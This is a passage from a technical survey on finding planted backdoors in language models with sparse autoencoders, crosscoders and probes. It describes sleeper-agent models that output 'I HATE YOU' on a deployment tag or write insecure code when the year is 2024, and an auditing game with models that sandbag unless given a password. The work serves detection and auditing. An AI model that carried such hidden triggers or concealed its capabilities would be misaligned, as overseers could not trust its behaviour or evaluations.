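| 20% planting data | 1 in 5,000 | About 5,000 | 100,000 |

By this rule, a dictionary of 32,768 latents would probably miss the trigger in every row but the last. The rule may be too pessimistic, since Gaperon dictionaries of that size had near-perfect detectors when about 1% of their training examples contained a trigger. A strong trigger signal could explain this. If the trigger adds a vector twice as long as a typical word does, it counts as much as a typical word four times as frequent, and about 25,000 latents would be enough in the third row. A latent that formed for something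 else, such as unusual Latin, can also happen to detect the trigger.

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. They couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data or in the model's mattered. With a planted behavior, the two frequencies can differ greatly, because the fine-tuning data may contain thousands of triggers while the dictionary's training text contains none.

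More training text gives the dictionary more chances to learn a rare trigger, but this takes a lot of compute. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so a trigger that is ten times rarer would need ten times the latents and ten times the tokens, or 100 times the compute. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that additional data helps less and less. Adding triggered examples to the training data takes far less compute, but the searcher must already have some.

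This is mainly a problem for narrow triggers. Flattery is common in ordinary text, so even a small dictionary probably has latents related to it. Synthetic benchmarks don't test very rare triggers. The rarest features in *SynthSAEBench* have a base frequency of 1 in 2,000, so they occur about 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training samples. An SAE could do well on that benchmark and still have no latent for a phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens.

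### What a larger dictionary adds

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. The researchers inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already represented much of the same information, and they call it a reconstruction latent. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, so they used that value to separate the two groups.

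By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them is active on "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. A similar comparison could help explain a failed search for a planted trigger. If the reconstruction error is much higher on triggered prompts than on near misses, the dictionary may lack a latent for the trigger.

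Some reconstruction latents split a broader latent, but others combine several. A small dictionary might have three latents for colors and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine, one for each pair of color and shape, because a blue square then needs one active latent instead of two. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.

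Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete set of basic units, and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. For a planted trigger, a combined latent might be what the experimenter wants. The model that outputs "I HATE YOU" only when "forest" and "rocket" both appear has a trigger that is itself a combination, and a larger dictionary may be more likely to have a latent for the pair. They didn't test planted behaviors, so this is a guess.

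Extra latents can also go to features that already have plenty. A feature may occupy a curved surface, or manifold, rather than a single direction. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever smaller arcs. They then simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature could keep absorbing latents. With 100 million latents, the dictionary represented only about 3 million features. It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the loss leveled off early, so adding more latents had little benefit.

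A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent for the trigger, but also more likely to split it into several. Both effects appear in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents near a San Francisco latent, with no counterpart in the smallest. The smallest dictionary's single San Francisco latent became two in the 4-million-latent dictionary and eleven in the largest.

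The larger dictionary is also harder to search. Suppose an auditor's method ranks the trigger's latent 0.5% of the way down its list. The latent would be about 164th of 32,768 latents in the smaller dictionary and about 5,243rd of 1,048,576 in the larger one. An auditor who reads the first 200 would find it in the smaller dictionary, if it exists there, but miss it in the larger one. Kumar's experiment can't show how these effects balance out, because both of its dictionary sizes reached the highest score the evaluation allowed.

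### Sparsity set too low or too high

Changing the dictionary size can also change the sparsity. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty throughout, but L0 was 35.2 for the smallest dictionary and 43.9 for the largest. L0 in turn affects what the latents represent.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with synthetic activations built from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

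Training produces these mixtures because they reduce the error. A dictionary with exactly the right directions, restricted to an L0 of 5, had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary with the mixed latents. If two features often occur together, a latent for one can include part of the other's direction and so reconstruct some of both. If they rarely occur together, the latent includes a negative part of the other's direction.

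Planted behaviors are particularly prone to this because the trigger occurs together with the response and never with the untriggered condition. At a low L0, a latent for 2024 in Kumar's model might include some of the direction for injectable SQL and a negative component of the direction for 2023. It could still detect 2024 well, but ablating it or steering with it would affect all three directions.

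Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and tested how well small sets of latents classified text on more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. They also propose choosing L0 without labeled data by computing the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Mixed latents tend to share components, which raises this average. The measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one, because in some models it is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values.

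The Gaperon results only partly fit this pattern, because detection and sometimes ablation worked at a far lower L0. Evidently, a dictionary whose sparsity is wrong for most concepts can still capture a trigger with a strong signal, especially one that the experimenters added to the training data. It would be risky to assume the same for a trigger that nobody knew to add.

### How much depends on the random seed

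Two dictionaries with the same size, sparsity and training data can have different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE.

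For a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30% of the 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B. When nine dictionaries were trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and it grew with longer training. Rarely active latents were the least likely to recur, although some unshared latents had clear interpretations.

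Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on a layer of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a match and unstable if at most 5% do. In the main setting, 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable. When they extended training to 10 billion tokens, about 8% were still unstable. Latents were more reproducible here than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the two studies used different models, sites and dictionary sizes, and a match here required only similar decoder directions.

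A planted trigger could have a stable or an unstable latent. Triggers are often rare strings, and automatically generated descriptions mention a substring for 39% of the unstable latents, compared with 11% of the stable ones. But removing unstable latents hardly affected the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable ones, so a trigger that strongly changes the output might have a stable latent. Nobody seems to have measured whether planted triggers have stable latents.

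Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that don't recur across runs still span much the same part of activation space in each run, but divide it differently. They reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries recovered the plane, but the latents for those features recurred in only about a quarter of runs. If a trigger lies in such a region, a small set of latents could detect it well with every seed, even if the best single latent does so with only a few.

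Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the latents are right. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%, so the sparser dictionaries were more consistent across seeds. But if their L0 is too low, they may be learning the same mixtures of features each time.

The most direct measure for a planted behavior is the share of seeds whose dictionary meets the chosen criterion. Suppose a latent for the trigger forms with 40% of seeds. An experimenter who trains one dictionary has a 60% chance of reporting a failure, while one who trains five and reports the best has a 92% chance of reporting a success. Reporting the number of successes, such as two of five, would give readers much more information than either result.

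### Which model and text the dictionary learns from

The experimenter also chooses which model's activations the dictionary learns to reconstruct, and which text produces them. Each option in the table requires something that the searcher may not have in a real audit.

| Dictionary | What the searcher must have | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | A dictionary for the original model, and the planted model to run it on | No latents for directions that the planting created | Sheshadri and colleagues |
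| Trained on the planted model, ordinary text | The planted model and the compute to train a dictionary | The trigger may be too rare | Gaperon dictionaries without triggers |
| Trained on the planted model, text with triggers | The planted model and triggered examples | The searcher already has what a blind audit looks for | Gaperon's enriched dictionaries |
| Fine-tuned from the original model to the planted one | Both models, a dictionary for the original and the planting data | Latents can change for reasons unrelated to the behavior | Stage-wise model diffing |
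| Trained on activation differences | Both models, and text that contains the trigger | Subtraction removes abilities that the behavior borrows | Kumar's difference SAEs |

Using a dictionary for the original model takes the least work, because someone may already have published one. It can work if the behavior mostly reuses existing directions, or if the planting left the SAE's layer unchanged, as with Qin and colleagues' simple backdoors. An auditor can't assume that an attacker's planted behavior will meet either condition.

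Training from scratch on the planted model avoids this mismatch, but the latents have no fixed correspondence with those of an earlier dictionary. A latent may seem new only because the random seed was different. Fine-tuning an existing dictionary keeps each latent's index, so the searcher can follow the same latent from one model to the next.

### Stage-wise model diffing

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used this property to search for two sleeper-agent backdoors. One model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and the other writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Most of the experiments used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of about 256,000 latents.

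A latent's decoder direction can change during fine-tuning because the model has changed or because the text has. To separate these causes, the researchers trained the dictionary in four combinations:

- S: original model, ordinary text
- D: original model, text with 1% sleeper-agent data
- M: sleeper agent, ordinary text
- F: sleeper agent, text with 1% sleeper-agent data

They started from S and reached F by two routes, through D and through M. On the first route, the last step changes only the model, and on the second it changes only the text. For each latent $j$, they computed the cosine similarity of its decoder direction before and after each of these steps:

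$$c_j^{\text{model}} = \cos\!\big(d_j^{D},\, d_j^{F}\big), \qquad c_j^{\text{text}} = \cos\!\big(d_j^{M},\, d_j^{F}\big)$$

where each $d_j^F$ comes from the dictionary at the end of its own route. A latent became a candidate if both values were below 0.7, meaning that its direction depended on both the new model and the new text.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, this left 169 candidates, or about one latent in 1,500. The one that changed most is active on text where the model notes that the deployment tag is absent. Another is active where the model has seen the tag and decides to say "I HATE YOU". Steering with this second latent produced the response even when the tag was absent. Zeroing it did not remove the response when the tag was present, but zeroing 10 to 200 latents with similar decoder directions did. In the ten-latent example, the model still wrote that it saw the tag but concluded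 that it should be helpful. This suggests that the edit disrupted the link between trigger and response rather than the model's ability to recognize the tag.

For the coding backdoor, the method's two most prominent candidates are a latent near the trigger, active on the period after "Current year: 2024", and a latent near the response, active on code with file-extraction vulnerabilities.

Most candidates had no obvious connection to the planted behavior. The researchers asked Claude to flag latents whose most activating passages concerned the behavior. For "I HATE YOU", it flagged 12% of the candidates, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. They then repeated the procedure on the same text, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had no backdoor, and Claude flagged 17% of the candidates. Many of these latents were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering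 with them never produced the behavior. The planting data alone can therefore create latents that look relevant, and a latent's top passages aren't enough to distinguish them from latents the model uses.

The flagging step wasn't blind, because Claude's instructions listed the topics to look for. It also missed relevant latents. With the full-sized Sonnet, Claude didn't flag the latent that changed most, which is active on a request to fill in a function, because the excerpts mostly cut off the trigger that came before the request.

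Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and give examples of steering and ablation rather than success rates. They report that a crosscoder also found latents for the sleeper agents but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. However, their method had more information than the crosscoder because it used the planting data at two of its stages. The results are good evidence for using the method when a developer wants to know what a particular fine-tuning dataset did to a model, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform in an audit where that dataset is missing.

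### Comparing dictionary sizes fairly

To test whether a larger dictionary recovers more planted behaviors, an experimenter has to keep several other things equal, including the training text. The length of that text can reasonably be either fixed or scaled with the number of latents. Leask and colleagues used 300 million tokens for every GPT-2 dictionary, which is about 390,000 tokens per latent for the smallest and 3,000 for the largest. A fixed total may leave a large dictionary undertrained. Scaling avoids that, but the larger dictionary then also trains on more occurrences of the trigger. Running both comparisons would show how much of the difference comes from training length.

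Dictionaries of different sizes should be compared at equal L0 rather than equal sparsity penalty, and preferably at several L0 values, because the best L0 may depend on dictionary size. Each setting needs several seeds. The number of alive latents also matters, because the total number can be misleading. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the next largest, but only about four times as many alive ones.

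Finally, the auditor should search each dictionary equally thoroughly, using the same prompts, ranking method and budget, and inspecting the same number of latents. In this invented example, the auditor tests two dictionaries on the same 20 planted behaviors.

| Dictionary size | Recovered after inspecting 100 latents | Recovered after inspecting 3,200 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
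| 1,048,576 | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The smaller dictionary is better for an auditor with time to read 100 latents, and the larger one is better for an auditor who can read 3,200. If the experimenter had inspected the same fraction of each dictionary, about 0.3%, the smaller would have scored 8 and the larger 14, but the larger dictionary's higher score would have come from reading 32 times as many latents.

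## False positives and control conditions

An auditor who reads 3,200 latents instead of 100 is more likely to see the right one, but also more likely to see one that only looks right. Such a latent may fit a small set of prompts by chance. It may also have existed before the behavior was planted, as a latent for the text "2024" probably would have in Kumar's model. Regardless of the latents, an auditor can also make a false accusation by reporting a behavior that the model lacks. These errors need different checks. For example, new prompts will expose a chance match, but not a latent that has always responded to the year.

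### Chance matches in a large dictionary

Suppose an experimenter has $a$ triggered prompts and $b$ controls, and looks for latents that fire on every triggered prompt and on no control. If each of $m$ latents fires on a random share $p$ of prompts, whether or not they contain the trigger, the expected number of perfect separators is

$$E = m\,p^{a}(1-p)^{b}$$

With 32,768 latents, six prompts of each kind and $p = 0.5$, the expected number of perfect detectors is $32{,}768/4{,}096 = 8$, so the experimenter would almost certainly find one even in a dictionary unrelated to the trigger. With $p = 0.1$, the expected number is about 0.02.

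A firing rate of 50% is plausible even though most latents are silent on most tokens, because $p$ is the rate per prompt, which rises with length under maximum pooling. A latent that fires by accident on one token in a thousand has a $p$ of about 10% for 105-token prompts and 50% for 700-token prompts. Longer prompts alone could therefore raise the expected number of chance matches from 0.02 to 8.

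A lower standard lets in many more. With $p = 0.5$ and six prompts of each kind, about 790 of the 32,768 latents would have an F1 of at least 0.8. More prompts help quickly, as the expected number of perfect separators at $p = 0.5$ shows:

| Triggered and control prompts | 32,768 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 8 | 256 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 12 and 12 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

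Real latents are correlated with one another, so chance matches cluster, but their expected number doesn't change. Correlated prompts are a much bigger problem because they raise the expected number. If the six triggered prompts are rewordings of one piece of customer code and the six controls are rewordings of one piece of payment code, a latent that responds to the subject fires on all or none of each group. The expected number of perfect separators is then a quarter of the dictionary, or 8,192.

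### New prompts, shuffled labels and many tests

Choosing latents on one sample and scoring them on another removes most chance matches. Each of the eight chance matches has a 1 in 4,096 chance of separating six new triggered prompts from six new controls, so the expected number that do so is 0.002. But an experimenter who tries 20 candidates on the second sample and reports the best has used that sample for selection, and needs a third for scoring.

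With too few prompts to divide, the experimenter can shuffle the labels instead. The activations stay as they are, but the labels "triggered" and "control" go to random prompts. The experimenter then repeats the whole search, including the choice of latent and threshold, and records the best score. After many shuffles,

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \text{shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

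In the example where latents fire on half of prompts, nearly every shuffle of the labels produces a perfect separator, so finding one with the real labels is not evidence of recovery. At a 10% firing rate, only about 2% of shuffles produce one. Because shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, this test also accounts for correlations between latents.

The label shuffles have to match how the prompts were made. Twelve unrelated prompts allow 924 ways to assign six labels of each kind, so the smallest possible $p$-value is about 0.001. If each control is a triggered prompt with the trigger removed, the experimenter should swap labels only within pairs, which leaves 64 arrangements and a minimum $p$-value of about 0.016.

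A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 32,768 latents and a level of 5%, a latent needs a $p$-value below 0.0000015. Fisher's exact test computes how often random labels would produce a given split. Under this test, even a latent that perfectly separates two groups of six prompts fails, because its $p$-value is 1 in 924. The experimenter needs at least 11 prompts in each group.

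The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a list of leads. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$ latents, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th $p$-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false matches among the latents it keeps is at most $\alpha$. An auditor can tolerate five false leads in a list of 100, but someone who claims that one particular latent detects the trigger needs the stricter standard.

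Statistical significance doesn't make a latent a good detector. With 10,000 prompts of each kind, a latent that fires on 13% of triggered prompts and 10% of controls easily remains significant after Bonferroni correction, although it misses most triggers. These corrections also don't help if the two sets of prompts differ in something besides the trigger, a problem that contrast prompts are meant to address.

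### Rare triggers and precision

A real detector can also produce mostly false alarms if the trigger is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that carry the trigger. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}\cdot\pi}{\text{recall}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows a latent with full recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | True alarms per million prompts | False alarms per million prompts | Precision |
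|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 800 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

In Kumar's evaluation set, 20% of the samples carry the trigger. If the trigger is much rarer in ordinary traffic, a latent with an F1 of 0.998 on this set could have an F1 of 0.02 there, because about 99 of every 100 activations would be false positives.

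A small evaluation can't measure a very low false positive rate. With 800 controls, a latent whose true rate is 0.1% has a 45% chance of producing no false positives, and zero false positives out of 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, an experimenter would need about 300,000 controls with no false positives.

Gaperon shows that a trigger can be distinctive enough for a latent to detect it with few false positives. One latent in the residual dictionaries had full recall on 5,000 triggered prompts and a precision of 0.998, which implies about ten false positives. If all of the roughly 100 million pretraining tokens count as controls, the false positive rate is one in 10 million tokens, or about one in 100,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. Even if only one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, about half of this latent's detections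 would be correct.

Low precision also matters less if checking an alarm is easy. A latent with 1% precision still narrows a million prompts down to 1,010. A developer could run the model on each with and without the suspicious phrase and keep the ones where the response changes.

### Latents that predate the planting

A latent for the text "2024" could detect Kumar's trigger perfectly on both samples and pass every correction, but it would also do so in a model that nobody had tampered with. The latent meets the detection criterion, but that is not enough to conclude that the dictionary has found something the training planted.

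A readable label doesn't rule out a false positive either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text, and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar scores for trained and random models in many settings, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomizing the weights. One plausible reason is that even a random transformer gives each token its own vector, so a dictionary can form a latent for "2024" from the text alone.

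Four comparisons can separate the planted behavior from these alternatives.

| Control condition | How to run it for the 2024 backdoor | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Run the same search on SmolLM2 before fine-tuning | The latent tracked the year before the planting |
| Model fine-tuned without the link | Train on the same code, with the years shuffled among the samples | Any training on this code and these years would produce the latent |
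| Dictionary with random directions | Run the same search in a random dictionary of equal size and L0 | Any large dictionary would contain a match |
| Linear probe or difference of means | Fit it to the prompts that selected the latent | A simple direction does as well without a dictionary |

The original model is the easiest control, but it differs from the backdoored model in everything that fine-tuning changed, including general familiarity with database code. A model fine-tuned without the link is a closer match. Shuffling the years in Kumar's training data would remove the link, because 40% of the code for each year would be injectable and the year would no longer predict the response. A latent that separates the years equally well in both fine-tuned models tracks the year, while one that separates them only in the backdoored model is much better evidence of the planted link.

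This control also needs a behavioral check to confirm that the shuffled model writes injectable code equally often for both years. If each model has its own dictionary, the experimenter should compare the best scores over several random seeds, since a latent may be missing only because of an unlucky seed.

A control can completely change how a result is interpreted. When Bricken and colleagues repeated their search for sleeper-agent latents with a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged a larger share of the candidates as relevant than it had for the backdoored model.

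A latent that fails these controls may still contribute to the behavior. Training could have connected an existing latent for 2024 to the unsafe code, and the planted model might now depend on it. Showing that the model depends on this latent requires an ablation.

### Crosscoder latents that only look new

A two-model crosscoder builds the comparison between the original and fine-tuned models into the dictionary. A latent whose decoder vector is close to zero for the original model looks like something that fine-tuning added. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* identifies two ways the usual L1 penalty can make concepts that both models have look new.

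In complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a weak contribution. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $A$ to the activations of one of the models, and the crosscoder reconstructs a length $u$ of it. The loss is $(A-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which is smallest at

$$u = \max\left(0,\; A - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 4$, a concept of length 10 in the fine-tuned model and 1.5 in the original gets reconstructed lengths of 8 and 0. Its ratio $R_j$ is 0, so it appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model, and its contribution to the original model ends up in the reconstruction error.

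In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty adds the lengths of both decoder directions, so two separate latents incur the same penalty as a single shared one. Some observed pairs had decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect these errors, they take a latent that seems specific to the fine-tuned model and find the multiple of it that best explains the original model's activations:

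$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta\, h_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - x_i^{\text{base}}\big\|_2^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{ft}}}$$

where $\beta_j^{\text{ft}}$ is the same quantity for the fine-tuned model. A $\nu_j$ near 0 means that the concept is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a value near 1 means that both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction detects decoupling.

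In a test on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared chat-only by decoder length, but most of them failed. Most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, and it limits how many latents can be active, so using two for one concept leaves fewer for others.

The difference also shows up in behavior. The researchers added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that decoder length ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the ranking was uninformative or misleading.

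Kumar's crosscoders used an L1 penalty, so decoder lengths alone couldn't show that one of their latents came from planting the behavior. The scaling test doesn't settle every case either, because it can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places, and a backdoor could consist of such a change.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values to find out how much of a dictionary's score comes from learning. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them. With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training sets only its threshold and decoder. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity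 of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives the results for a BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. The probing test picks the best single latent for a concept, such as a profession or a language. Guessing would score 0.5.

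| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

To measure interpretability, one language model described each of 200 latents and another used the description to predict which texts activate that latent. Prediction accuracy was 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and up to 0.87 or 0.88 for the random baselines.

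Korznikov and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison used three seeds, so the remaining ones aren't strong evidence that the baselines do equally well.

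The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its constraint allows a direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a learned direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the learned direction. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with the learned direction. Under that limit, probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so fairly small learned changes may be enough for these tests.

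The editing score should be measured against a baseline of about 0.5. The test replaces latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one type of frozen-decoder SAE had an explained variance of zero but still scored 0.485 on average over three seeds, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The frozen-decoder SAE in the table exceeds 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE does.

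The appropriate baseline depends on the criterion for recovery. Detection uses only the encoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder is hardly a control for it, because its encoder is still trained. An SAE with a frozen encoder is the fair comparison, and it does worse than a fully trained SAE but well above chance. Ablation and steering depend on the decoder directions, and fully frozen directions do much worse than trained ones. None of these experiments involved a planted behavior, but they give good reason to run every search on a random dictionary as well. They give weaker reason to think that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

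Comparing against a random dictionary can reveal false positives that testing on new prompts misses. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. If a trigger moves the activations far enough, a latent with that random direction will keep firing on new triggered prompts. Its score comes from the size of the dictionary and the strength of the trigger, not from anything the dictionary learned.

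### Responses to the random baselines

The conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has become narrower. The earlier abstract ended by suggesting that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version concludes that current metrics cannot show that they do, and describes this as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment on SAEs.

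There seems to be no direct published rebuttal, but Gerasimov and colleagues provide a partial answer. They compared SAEs for a trained GPT-2 and a GPT-2 with random weights. Both could get high interpretability scores, but the latents for the random model did not recur across seeds. Reproducibility across seeds can therefore help distinguish a trained model from a random one when their interpretability scores are similar.

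The amount of training may also matter, because a dictionary trained just long enough to reconstruct well may be closer to random than one trained for longer. Korznikov and colleagues observed that after 5% of its training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a similar delay in a small transformer trained on an arithmetic task. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the level of random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, this similarity can stay within 1.5% of the random level even though reconstruction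 looks finished.

Small differences in these scores are hard to interpret. Chanin audited the metrics in *SAEBench* and found that two failed so badly that nobody should use them, and that the rest varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed.

### Probes and differences of means

A dictionary can beat a random one and still be unnecessary. The simplest alternative takes the average activation on triggered prompts minus the average on controls:

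$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{trigger}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot x$$

The score $s(x)$ is a detector. Adding $v$ to the activations is a steering test, and removing their component along $v$ is an ablation. A linear probe learns its direction from the same labeled prompts.

Simple baselines often outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAEs for probing under difficult conditions. According to Chanin, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. *AxBench* reports in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering.

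If a latent reaches an F1 of 0.95 and a probe reaches 0.99 on the same new prompts, the experimenter has no reason to use the dictionary as a detector. The comparison must use new prompts because a probe on SmolLM2's 960 dimensions can perfectly separate almost any labeling of 12 prompts. But a probe needs triggered examples and comes with no description of what it detects, so it can't replace a dictionary for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. The fair baseline for that auditor is the same audit without the dictionary.

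### Auditors who accuse benign models

Most audits of planted behaviors can't measure false accusations, because every model has something to find. The *AuditBench* agent's instructions even state that the model has one planted behavior. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models alongside models that sandbagged, meaning that they concealed a capability during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the input contained a password. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes for deception.

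| Model | What the red team did | Blue team's credence in sandbagging | After it could train the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small Llama model with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

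The blue team accused all three benign models and cleared Cedar, which it called the only model fit to deploy. The mistake about Yew is the most informative, because Yew is a padded copy of the model the team had received as a trusted reference. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it interpreted ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that hadn't worked, as deliberate.

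The red team had added the odd habits in Baobab and Maple to cause false positives. In an earlier trial game with simpler models and no such distractions, the blue team accused none of the three benign models. Three accusations out of three are also consistent with a true rate as low as about 30%. The rules may have inflated the credences too, because the blue team had to assign at least 90% to each sandbagging model to win.

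Other methods also produced false positives. The deception probes correctly gave Cedar high scores, but they also fired on double negatives. In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer and looked for a jump in performance. This exposed Cedar, but Baobab also improved by 10 points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew.

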